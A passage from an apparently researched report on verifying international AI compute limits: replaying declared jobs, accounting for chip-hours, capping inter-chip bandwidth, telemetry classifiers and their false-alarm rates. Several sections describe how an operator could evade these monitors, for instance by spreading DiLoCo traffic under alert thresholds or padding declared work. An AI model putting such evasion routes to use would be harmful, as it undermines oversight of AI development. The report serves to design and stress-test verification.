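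Neither set of experiments covered training, where the backward pass more often uses routines that add numbers in a varying order. Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. For an agreement that permits small training runs, Baker and colleagues propose that the operator save the model at intervals. The verifier would pick two consecutive saves at random and check that running the declared code on the declared data turns the earlier one into the later one.

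An evader could try to fake this by submitting "training" code that merely copies in weights computed elsewhere. Checking that the code has the structure of real training would help. So would requiring the training data to be in random order, which defeats tricks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. But in some reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance. Baker and colleagues say that these defenses have had only limited testing and that new attacks remain possible.

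### Making the declared work add up

Compute accounting is meant to detect jobs that the operator never recorded. The verifier measures how much work the site's chips did and checks whether the declared jobs account for all of it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, and each can make an honest operator look guilty.

In the simplest version, the verifier counts chip-hours, for instance with an electricity meter on each server, and works out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken. The expected number depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, which varies from below 1 percent to about 90 percent.

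Suppose a site runs 1,000 chips for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours. Its programs achieve 35 percent utilization, and the operator declares every job. The declared work equals 8,400 chip-hours at peak speed. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator would reach 40 percent, the declared jobs account for only 21,000 chip-hours. The other 3,000 appear to be missing only because the operator's software is slower than the verifier assumed.

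The verifier could close the gap by assuming 35 percent instead, but then an evader that secretly reached 40 percent could finish the same declared work in 21,000 chip-hours and have 3,000 a day left for undeclared work. At the rate Scher and colleagues used, that is enough to reach the lower compute limit of 10²² operations every day. The assumed utilization therefore works like a classifier's threshold. Baker and colleagues would base it on what operators achieve in practice. They would also help slow operators improve, perhaps with compensation, since helping a rival run its chips faster transfers technology.

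The second method estimates the number of operations from power draw. It suits inference better than training, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the declared job strictly needs. Inference normally involves no such repetition. The verifier could cap repetition in training, but a strict cap would make permitted training considerably less efficient.

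The third method compares the measured power pattern with the pattern that each declared job should produce. This is easier than identifying a job from scratch because the operator's declaration gives the classifier something specific to test. Kimpson's monitor is a small working example. Kimpson recorded 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours, including some in which training and inference took turns on one chip or ran on it side by side. All the AI jobs used a single small model, so they were much less varied than the jobs in a commercial data center. Baker and colleagues warn that an evader might fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its power pattern.

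An evader can also inflate the declared total by claiming to have run the same job twice or by declaring code full of calculations that the chips never performed. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues expect the unperformed calculations to be the hardest part to police.

These checks assume that the declared jobs are AI jobs, but the same chips can also run physics simulations or screen drug candidates. Baker and colleagues offer several ways to account for such work. The operator could show it to the verifier if it isn't sensitive, move it to ordinary processors, or do the task with a neural network so that the usual checks apply. The verifier could rerun part of a simulation between two saved states, or recheck a random sample of the drug candidates. It could also examine the code or the movement of data to classify the job as non-AI.

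A weather service could probably use that last option, but a weapons laboratory could not, and rewriting its simulations for ordinary processors might take years. If the verifier settled for classifying the laboratory's work as non-AI, it would again be relying on a classifier in the most sensitive cases.

### Capping the traffic between chips

A third mechanism, a strict limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips, makes large training runs impractical and so reduces the need to detect them. Developers train a large model on many groups of chips at once, and the groups must exchange weight updates after each step. Inference needs little such exchange, so the limit would leave most inference unaffected.

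*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the data transfer needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, a group of chips would have to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes per step, with a step roughly every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips serving the model to users needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. Under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending the data for one training step would take more than 15 days.

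Their prototype, supervised by a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, was much smaller. It connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds and raised an alert if it went above 1 megabyte a second or 2 gigabytes in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then ran lawful and forbidden jobs:

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
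| Training two language models in the ordinary way | 2–3 GB per second |
| Training with rare exchanges (DiLoCo) | bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Generating text | about 10 KB per second |

DiLoCo is a training method in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alert. This was an unsophisticated attempt to evade the limit. An evader who spread the same 100 gigabytes evenly, at just under 2 gigabytes an hour, would have finished the transfer in about 50 hours without triggering either alert.

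Larger models are harder to hide this way. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 500 ten-second steps take 83 minutes, after which the groups would again need 15 days to exchange uncompressed updates under the cap. The cap therefore works best against the largest runs, unless developers find ways to train with far less communication.

The limit had a small effect on lawful jobs. The image generator came close to it while answering only one request every two seconds, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded it. At 1 megabyte a second, a model with 70 billion weights, stored in the usual 16-bit format, would take about 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or loading approved models from a server that the verifier trusts. They did not test weather simulations, or the experiments that take up a good part of developers' computing. Permitted training on many servers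 would need clusters without the limit, which the verifier would have to monitor some other way.

They also left out reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of weights. Both need less communication, so they might fit under the limit. The monitoring program also ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily have falsified its reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted connections that would limit how many chips can work together, but it lists protection against tampering as an unsolved problem.

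Still, a hardware-enforced cap has one clear diplomatic advantage over an alert alone, which only produces another flag. When a lawful job exceeds the cap, it runs slowly, and no state has to accuse another.

### What it costs and what it reveals

A classifier needs sensors at every site, but only flagged operators have to explain themselves. Record checking requires every operator to install taps, keep logs, store data and accept guards or cameras around the equipment. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept this only if it adds less than 10 percent, and preferably less than 1 percent, to the cost of the hardware. These limits are design goals, since nobody has built the whole system.

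Most estimates of the overhead from individual parts are low. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing users' data for a month would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them. Making a model's output independent of the batch size reduced processing speed by about 20 percent at one company, Thinking Machines, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal losses with its own software. Logging the batch size, as Cankaya proposes, avoids these losses.

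Secrecy is the harder objection. To make replay possible, the ministry must store intercepted communications that it might otherwise delete, and a commercial operator must store customers' medical records. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting data after a few days if no discrepancy appears, or letting large customers keep their own logs. But deleting data that soon prevents the verifier from returning to old records with better software, which is one attraction of commit and replay.

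A further difficulty is that the evaluation room contains computers that a rival government trusts and the ministry does not. CIVET, a precedent from nuclear arms control, analyzed radiation readings from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it passed. It used simple hardware that both sides could inspect. Rerunning a modern AI model takes far more complex machines, and Cankaya writes that three decades of work on electronics that both sides can trust has produced only extremely simple chips. The evaluation room therefore relies on comparing results from computers that different parties trust. A malicious computer could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement. Cankaya proposes a limit on how many such faults the two sides will tolerate, so frequent faults would be grounds for suspicion.

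Zero-knowledge proofs could make the room unnecessary. These are cryptographic proofs that a computation gave a certain result, and they reveal nothing else about it. They are still slow. One system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. But the verifier could ask for proofs of only a sample of the fleet's inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the fleet's inference broke the rules. The proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce a chip's rounding, so for now the verifier would have to accept approximate matches and set a threshold for them.

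## Which lawful workloads look like training

Even a verifier who relies mainly on records might use a classifier to decide which to check first, so both sides need to know which lawful jobs it will flag. A large training run keeps its chips busy for days, repeats the same cycle every few seconds, and moves a lot of data between chips. Many lawful jobs share some of these traits, including training that the agreement permits and other work that only resembles training.

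### Models that learn from their own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, divides the work into three repeating stages. First, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing bugs in code, and each attempt receives a score. A training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, the program copies the new weights to the chips that generate the attempts.

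The generating stage is inference, and it takes up most of the computing. *Laminar* (2025) puts its share of the total time at up to 83.1 percent for reasoning tasks. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection described a four-week run on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model made more than 100 million attempts, and 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated answers for every chip that trained it. A classifier that judged each chip separately should label most of them as inference.

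Chips that train a model can draw less power than chips that generate text for the training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. While the larger reasoning model was learning from its own attempts, each generating chip drew an estimated 600 watts. Each training chip drew only 130 to 220 watts, because it spent about three quarters of its time waiting for the generated answers. Morrison and colleagues call the generating part "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". In this run, a rule based on high power draw would have flagged the generating chips instead of the training chips, even though training may need three times the energy of inference for the same text.

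Regular delivery of new weights is a more distinctive sign. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sent about 260 gigabytes of weights to 24 generating chips after every step, and generation paused for 15 to 18 seconds. But developers have commercial reasons to remove these pauses. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the chips kept generating while they received new weights, which made the process up to four times faster.

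In *TIDE* (2026), chips that have no more answers to generate switch to training while the others finish. In one example with eight chips, the switches came 249, 271 and 341 seconds into a step, and idle time fell from 20.8 to 3.2 percent. A single chip can therefore produce several minutes of inference windows followed by training windows, even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

Whether a flag on reinforcement learning is a false alarm depends on the size of the run. At the rate per chip that Scher and colleagues used, 10,500 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in four weeks, which is 26 times the upper limit in their draft. GB300s are faster than H100s, so the draft would forbid Reflection's run. The draft would allow a few days of the same work on 16 H100s. An agreement also has to specify whether generated attempts count toward the compute limit. If they don't,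 about four fifths of the computing in Reflection's run would not be counted.

Some companies train models on their customers' requests instead of practice tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Cursor updates its larger Composer model as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Each update uses billions of tokens from users and adjusts all the model's weights. *CLaaS* (2026) offers a similar service for any AI agent that communicates through a chat interface.

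This kind of training has no natural end, so a compute limit is hard to apply to it. At the same rate, 16 H100s training continuously would take ten weeks to reach 10²³ operations, the draft's ceiling for further training of existing models. With an update every five hours, those ten weeks could count as one forbidden run or 336 small permitted ones, depending entirely on the agreement's wording.

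An assistant can also learn after every answer. *Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) describes a server that answered a question, then immediately ran a backward pass on the same chip and updated an adapter, a set of about a million extra weights attached to a model with 1.5 billion. Six answers of 64 tokens each took 77 seconds, including 45 seconds for the backward passes and updates. At that pace, a 30-second window contains about two updates and more training than serving. Memory use during serving also rose from 3 to 16 gibibytes, because the server had to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. A classifier that flagged every window from this server would be correct that the chip was training, even though the training is tiny and the customer sees only a chatbot.

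### Serving and training on the same chips

Demand for an AI service rises and falls over the day, and owners want to use their expensive chips during the quiet hours. Lyra, a scheduling system described in *ModelLess* (2026), lends idle chips from an inference cluster to training jobs and takes them back when customers return. An evader who served customers by day and trained in secret by night would produce the same daily pattern. The system that *ModelLess* introduces also lends spare capacity for other work, including the generating stage of reinforcement learning, and can reclaim it within seconds, so part of a training run may take place on chips assigned to a customer-facing service.

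Other systems mix training with serving customers much more finely. *FlexLLM* (2024) handles customers' requests and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, in the same pass through the network. It fits up to 384 tokens of fine-tuning into each pass while keeping a model with 13 billion weights responding within 50 milliseconds per token. A 30-second window would contain about 600 such passes, and because each is partly training, shorter windows would not separate the two.

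A service may also train a small draft model to speed up its main model. In speculative decoding, the draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. Another system called *TIDE* (2026) keeps training the draft model during live serving. An H100 was 6.76 times as fast as AMD's older MI250 at inference but only 2.44 times as fast at training, so the system used the H100s to serve customers and the MI250s to train. Once the draft model had learned enough, the system produced 8 to 22 percent more output than when all the chips served customers. A verifier would find a small training job running permanently beside an ordinary service.

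In all three cases the classifier detects real training, and the flag is false only if the agreement permits that training. Batch inference changes no weights, but a classifier could easily mistake its steady, synchronized load for training. *Valve* (2026) fills the gaps on serving chips with inference that no customer is waiting for, which removes the ups and downs typical of a public service. Batch inference spread over several chips also runs in lockstep, whereas in 32 percent of the live services in Valve's records, chips serving the same model were busy at only partly overlapping times.

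### Scientific simulation

A weather simulation looks like a training run because both alternate between calculating and exchanging data for days, and both save their state at intervals. The simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns them to different chips. At each of thousands of time steps, every chip calculates new values for its own blocks and exchanges the values at the edges with its neighbors. Any flag on the simulation is a false alarm because it doesn't train a model.

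Ansari (2026) concluded in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study that measured how many false alarms such monitoring would produce.

Numerical precision used to help distinguish simulations from AI training. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI developers can use 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's chips have special units, called tensor cores, for low-precision matrix multiplication. A chip doing mostly 64-bit arithmetic outside these cores was probably not training a model.

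Emulation is making this less reliable. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains the most common method, the Ozaki scheme. The software splits each matrix of high-precision numbers into several matrices of 8-bit integers, multiplies these on the tensor cores, and combines the exact partial products. Similarly, one can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit multiplications: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, each shifted to the correct place value and added.

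Emulation is faster despite the extra multiplications because AI chips run much faster at low precision. Nvidia's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST* lists 40 trillion native 64-bit operations per second for the company's B200 chip, against 150 trillion for emulated matrix multiplication. Nvidia has built emulation into its standard mathematics library. It reports that a related method for 32-bit numbers made matrix products 2.4 times faster in ecTrans, a weather forecasting library.

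Simulations and AI workloads are also beginning to share number formats. Uchino and Ozaki (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, note that several recent chips have less capacity for 8-bit integers, so they adapted the method for emulating double precision to 8-bit floating-point numbers, which AI developers also use. Ansari mentions a proposal to recognize AI by the share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add numbers. Simulations that use emulated double precision would raise that share too.

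Emulation speeds up only matrix multiplication, so a simulation that spends most of its time on other operations keeps its old signature. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speedups of up to 13.2 times, but the laboratory is investigating hidden drawbacks that depend on the data. AMD is less enthusiastic than Nvidia because emulation needs a lot of extra memory, according to the reference page *Ozaki scheme*. Simulation centers will therefore differ in how much their work resembles AI, and a center may look more like an AI cluster after a software update.

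### Jobs that share part of a training step

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). During prefill, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory once and uses them for many tokens, as it does in training, whereas during decoding it has to fetch them again for every token. A company that summarizes or sorts a large archive uses much of its computing for prefill.

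Decoding and reading a prompt differ in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Counting only the weights, decoding for a single user has an intensity of about 1, while reading a 512-token prompt has an intensity of about 512.

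Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity could identify training. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried (35 percent) fell within training's range, including image classifiers running large batches. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training's intensity almost exactly, while decoding stayed limited by memory. Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations as difficult cases, so 35 percent is not an estimate for ordinary data centers. The overlap rules out using arithmetic intensity alone to identify training, and their classifier also tracks how signals change over time.

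In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights while it answers. Derehag cites TempLoRA, which trains a temporary adapter on the text the model has just written to help it continue a long document. The hardware runs a backward pass and an update, so flagging the workload as training is technically correct. If the agreement defines training by those operations, the workload is a very small permitted run. If it defines training as making a new model, a temporary adapter may fall outside the definition.

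Interpretability research can also look like training. To find out which words or internal parts of a model influenced an answer, researchers often run a backward pass and record the results. Doing this across a large collection of texts repeats nearly the whole training cycle and uses much more energy than ordinary inference. But the researchers never update the weights, so flagging this work as training would be a mistake.

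A fast power sensor could in principle detect that difference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power draw dips briefly, while it stays fairly flat for the rest of the cycle.

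A missing dip does not prove that the job is interpretability research, because training programs can postpone the update. In gradient accumulation, the program runs several batches forward and backward, then updates the weights once for all of them. Gargiulo and Kulp included this method but chose the number of batches so that every five-second recording contained at least one complete update. A developer who updated the weights once a minute would produce many five-second windows with backward passes and no dip. The verifier would therefore have to record for longer before clearing an interpretability job.

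### The telemetry classifier on undisguised jobs

The best published evidence on false alarms from chip telemetry comes from Rahman and Tajdari. They ran and recorded 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 neither. They tested their classifier only on runs it had not been fitted to. It classified 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly and flagged 3.06 percent of the lawful windows.

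Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline without disguised training, but the figures cover 1,396 runs. The full collection contains 421 runs of disguised training and only 983 others, so at least 413 of the 1,396 must have been disguised. Their institute's page about the study likewise describes the 98.2 percent as accuracy "across the whole corpus". Elsewhere in the paper, they report 100 percent accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier had examples from all nine chip models.

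The disguised runs are all training, so they don't count toward the false-alarm rate, which covers only lawful windows. They can still raise it, because a classifier fitted to training that imitates inference will tend to flag more real inference. This may explain why 3.06 percent of lawful windows were flagged in one test and apparently none in the other. The 3.06 percent is therefore the better guide for a verifier who expects cheating. A provider who trusts its customers might see a lower rate.

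The published rates imply that the classifier flagged about 380 of roughly 12,000 lawful windows in the test. Rahman and Tajdari do not break the flags down by job. The 537 lawful runs averaged about 23 windows each, so the flags could be scattered over most of the runs or cover some 16 runs from start to finish. A persistence rule such as Kimpson's, which ignores isolated flags, would remove most of the scattered ones but would not help an operator whose job the classifier always misclassifies. Successive windows also overlap by half, which makes consecutive false alarms more likely.

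When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the fitting and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent. Accuracy was somewhat lower on unfamiliar workloads. They fitted a classifier to all the undisguised workloads except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each workload, which gave an average accuracy of 97.6 percent. That average covers both training and lawful work, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The missing workload also often closely resembled others used in the fitting.

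The version intended for real use classifies jobs in two stages. The first stage decides whether a job is AI, largely from absolute levels such as power draw and peak memory use. The second ignores those levels and uses the shape and rhythm of the signals to decide between training and inference. If emulation leads the first stage to classify a simulation as AI, the second can label it only as training or inference. It would probably label the simulation as training because its time steps are regular.

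### What the lawful test sets leave out

A false-alarm rate applies only to the kinds of lawful work the researchers tested. Rahman and Tajdari's 352 inference runs consisted of 264 with language models, 49 with image classifiers and 39 with other models, such as speech recognition. The other 185 lawful runs included 65 of scientific calculations, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, and 34 on idle chips. An idle chip is easy to tell from one that is training, so those 34 runs probably lowered the rate.

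Rahman and Tajdari list several gaps themselves, including inference services with many users, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. Serving many users is probably the most common workload in a large AI data center. They also ran every test on a single server with at most eight chips. Their scientific workloads were limited to calculations such as Fourier transforms and simple simulations of moving bodies, so none involved the heavy data exchange between servers that makes a large simulation resemble training.

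Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy in classifying 930 undisguised recordings, of which 510 were training, 170 inference and 250 non-AI work. In every inference recording, the model processed prompts in batches as large as those used for training. This made the comparison demanding, since the jobs differed only in whether they trained, but it left out decoding, the phase in which a chatbot writes its answer. The non-AI recordings covered an idle chip and 24 small routines, such as sorting or copying data, each repeated in a loop. A real simulation combines many such routines and switches between them. The study also used only one chip, so it could not include data exchange between chips.

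Kimpson's recordings were longer and did include decoding, but only by one small model. The non-AI work was again basic operations, plus decoys designed to repeat at regular intervals.

The table compares the two larger test sets with some of the lawful jobs most likely to cause false alarms:

| Lawful job | Reason for a flag | Tested by Rahman and Tajdari | Tested by Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|---|
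| Serving many users, with batch work in the gaps | Mistaken for training | No | No |
| Large simulation on several servers | Mistaken for training | Only smaller calculations on one server | Only single routines on one chip |
| Backward passes without weight updates | Mistaken for training | None listed | None listed |
| Small reinforcement learning run | Permitted training | None listed | None listed |
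| Service that learns from its users | Permitted training | Only as a disguise | Only a similar mixture, as a disguise |

Researchers could fill the first three gaps by recording more lawful jobs. A classifier fitted to recordings of real simulations and busy chatbots would probably misclassify them less often. A verifier could ask public computing centers for such recordings before an agreement took effect.

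More recordings would not solve the problem in the last row. Rahman and Tajdari tried to hide training by updating a model as it answered questions, and by mixing each portion of training with 2 to 20 times as much inference. They labeled both as evasion and fitted the classifier to catch them. But Jackson and colleagues describe updating a model from its users' responses as a way to improve a commercial product. If researchers added such services to the lawful set, the classifier would receive nearly identical signals with opposite labels. It could then stop flagging the pattern, which would let evaders through, or keep flagging it and raise a false alarm on every company that works this way.

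## How many false alarms a fleet would produce, and where to set the threshold

Even a classifier that is rarely wrong will make many mistakes if it classifies enough windows. The example below is invented, apart from the error rates. An agreement covers 100,000 chips, and the verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which flagged 98.9 percent of training windows and 3.06 percent of lawful ones in their main test. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agreement forbids all training and nobody disguises it.

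### Nine million flags a day

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, placed end to end. A chip that does only lawful work would get about 88 flags a day, or one every 16 minutes, and the whole fleet would get 8.8 million a day. Rahman and Tajdari's windows overlapped by half, which would double both daily totals.

How useful those flags are depends on the base rate, the share of windows that come from forbidden training. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to 100 chips training around the clock. If those chips were H100s, they would take about four months to reach the upper compute limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

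| | Windows a day | Share flagged | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 288,000 | 98.9% | 285,000 |
| Lawful work | 287,712,000 | 3.06% | 8,804,000 |
| Total | 288,000,000 | | 9,089,000 |

Only 285,000 of the 9,089,000 flags, or 3.1 percent, are genuine. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Before the flag, the odds that a window is forbidden training are 1 to 999. A flag is 32.3 times as likely on a forbidden window as on a lawful one (98.9 percent divided by 3.06 percent), a number called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 32.3 to 999, or a probability of 3.1 percent.

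Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39 percent, meaning that more than 97 of every 100 flags in their test were correct. The same classifier produces both figures. Working backward from their rates, about 54 percent of the test windows must have been training. People who build a classifier need many examples of what it should find, whereas a verifier hopes there are none. With the detection and false-alarm rates held constant, the share of genuine flags falls with the base rate:

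| Base rate | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 54% (the published test) | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

The classifier's score needs the same correction. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of training when half of all windows contain training. That score has a likelihood ratio of 9, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of training is 0.9 percent. An official who reported the score to a minister as a 90 percent chance would overstate the probability a hundredfold.

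Intrusion detection software, which watches a computer network for break-ins, has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. The same is true in the fleet example, where raising the detection rate from 98.9 to 100 percent would leave the share of flags that are genuine at about 3 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise that share to 24 percent.

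Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. As a rough guide, Bayes' rule implies that if a detector catches nearly every real case, half of its flags are genuine when its false-alarm rate is about equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06 percent to 0.1 percent to reach that point.

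### Combining windows into cases

No verifier would pursue nine million flags one by one. A persistence rule like Kimpson's, which requires three flags in five consecutive windows, would remove most false alarms if errors were independent from one window to the next. If each lawful window had a 3.06 percent chance of a flag, three or more flags would occur in about 0.027 percent of five-window blocks. With 576 blocks per chip per day, the fleet would have about 16,000 false alarms a day instead of 8.8 million.

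A slightly stricter rule would remove nearly all of the false alarms. If the verifier required ten flags out of 20 windows (ten minutes in total), a lawful chip would trip the rule about once in ten billion attempts, and the fleet would produce roughly one false alarm every two years. A chip that was training would still almost always trip the rule.

But real errors tend to occur together. Kimpson also applied the three-of-five rule to a conventional classifier fitted to labeled examples of training. The classifier flagged at most 1.5 percent of windows while the chip was lawfully generating text. Independent errors at that rate would trip the rule about once every eight hours, but the classifier tripped it three times in 28 minutes. Consecutive windows in this monitor shared four of their five seconds, so a single odd moment could affect several of them.

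The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if one error makes another no more likely and 1 if all windows of a job are right or wrong together. When every pair of windows has the same correlation, *n* windows provide only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the 2,880 windows in a day are equivalent to about ten independent windows, and a second day of monitoring would add almost no information.

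A lawful job that resembles training is close to the extreme case, where ρ is 1. Kimpson fitted one classifier to 300 recordings that followed an earlier published design, then applied it to a chip that was lawfully processing prompts. The classifier flagged all 170 windows. No persistence rule can clear a job like that, because the false flags persist just as flags from real training would.

The number of false cases therefore depends on how many jobs the fleet runs that look like training from start to finish but aren't. Suppose the 100,000 chips run 20,000 jobs a month and 0.5 percent of them are of this kind. The verifier will have 100 false cases a month, no matter how long it watches each job or how many flags it requires.

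Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate is not enough to tell whether 0.5 percent is realistic, because the number of false cases depends on how the errors are distributed. There would be almost none if the errors were scattered, but 612 a month (3.06 percent of 20,000 jobs) if they covered whole jobs of similar size. Either distribution is consistent with 8.8 million false flags a day.

Job size also complicates the count. A single lawful job on 2,000 chips, flagged in every window, produces 5.8 million flags a day, almost two thirds of the fleet's total. The verifier can group those flags into one case only if it knows which chips were working together, either from the operator's records or because the chips' signals rise and fall in step.

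Correlation also limits how much evidence repeated flags provide. Someone who treated the flags as independent would multiply the odds of forbidden training by the likelihood ratio of 32.3 for each flag. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, two flags would raise the probability of forbidden training to 51 percent. Three flags, from a minute and a half of data, would raise it to 97 percent and seem to justify an inspection.

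The correct calculation compares whole jobs. A forbidden run is almost certain to be flagged persistently, and 0.5 percent of lawful jobs are too, so the likelihood ratio is about 200 whether the flags continue for an hour or a month. If one of the 20,000 jobs is a forbidden run, the verifier has 101 persistently flagged jobs, each with about a 1 percent chance of being the forbidden run.

The verifier must also say whether its base rate counts windows or jobs. The month-long forbidden run on 390 H100s described earlier would account for 0.39 percent of the fleet's windows but only 0.005 percent of its jobs. Combining a base rate for windows with a false-alarm rate for jobs would make the run seem nearly 80 times as likely as it is.

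*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* contains the most careful published method for combining window scores into a decision about a run. The power meter's software scores each five-minute window and compares the score with those of 5,000 simulated lawful windows. It then calculates *p*, the share of simulated windows that score at least as high, which is small when the window looks unusual. The software converts *p* to a factor of 1 / (2√*p*), multiplies the factors of successive windows, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

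An ordinary lawful window, with *p* around 0.5, multiplies the running product by about 0.7, so the product usually shrinks. The method is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated lawful days, it raised three false alarms, about as expected.

That guarantee assumes that the windows are independent and that real lawful work resembles the simulated work. If a lawful machine has a regular rhythm and its windows outscore all 5,000 reference windows, each has a *p* of about 1 in 5,000 and a factor of about 35. Two such windows multiply to about 1,250, so the alarm sounds after ten minutes. The paper warns that a persistent background load at a real facility could make false alarms correlated for weeks, and recommends calibrating the test on that facility's own windows.

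### Deriving a threshold from costs

Once flags have become cases, someone has to decide how strong a case must be before the verifier acts. The decision depends on four quantities:

- π, the probability that the job is forbidden before anyone looks at the evidence, which is the base rate for jobs of that kind
- *L*, the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely the evidence is if the job is forbidden as if it is lawful
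- C_false, the harm from acting against a lawful job (called U earlier)
- C_miss, the harm from leaving a forbidden job alone (called M earlier)

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence are π*L* to (1 − π). Leaving the job alone risks C_miss if it is forbidden, and acting risks C_false if it is lawful. Acting is better when π*L* × C_miss is greater than (1 − π) × C_false. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

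*L* > (1 − π) C_false / (π C_miss).

The right-hand side contains everything a sensor cannot measure. It rises when forbidden training is rarer or a wrong action does more harm, and falls when a missed run does more harm.

The earlier table of 1,000 invented jobs, 50 of them forbidden, shows how this rule picks a threshold on a classifier's score. The likelihood ratio for each range of scores is the share of forbidden jobs in that range divided by the share of lawful jobs in it:

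| Score | Forbidden jobs | Lawful jobs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 30 (60%) | 19 (2%) | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 15 (30%) | 38 (4%) | 7.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 4 (8%) | 133 (14%) | 0.57 |
| Below 0.2 | 1 (2%) | 760 (80%) | 0.03 |

Before any evidence, the odds that a job is forbidden are 1 to 19. If acting on a lawful job is as harmful as missing a forbidden one, *L* must exceed 19, so the threshold should be 0.8. If acting on a lawful job does a third as much harm, *L* must exceed 6.3 and the threshold falls to 0.5. If it does a hundredth as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.2. If only one job in 1,000 were forbidden, *L* would have to exceed 333 in the one-third case, and no score on this classifier gives an *L* near that.

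An average likelihood ratio can overstate the evidence from a job that scores just above the threshold. In the table, all jobs above 0.5 taken together have a ratio of 15, but a job that scores 0.55 belongs to a group with a ratio of only 7.5. The ratio of 32.3 for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is also an average over every flagged window, so a window just above the threshold is weaker evidence than that ratio implies.

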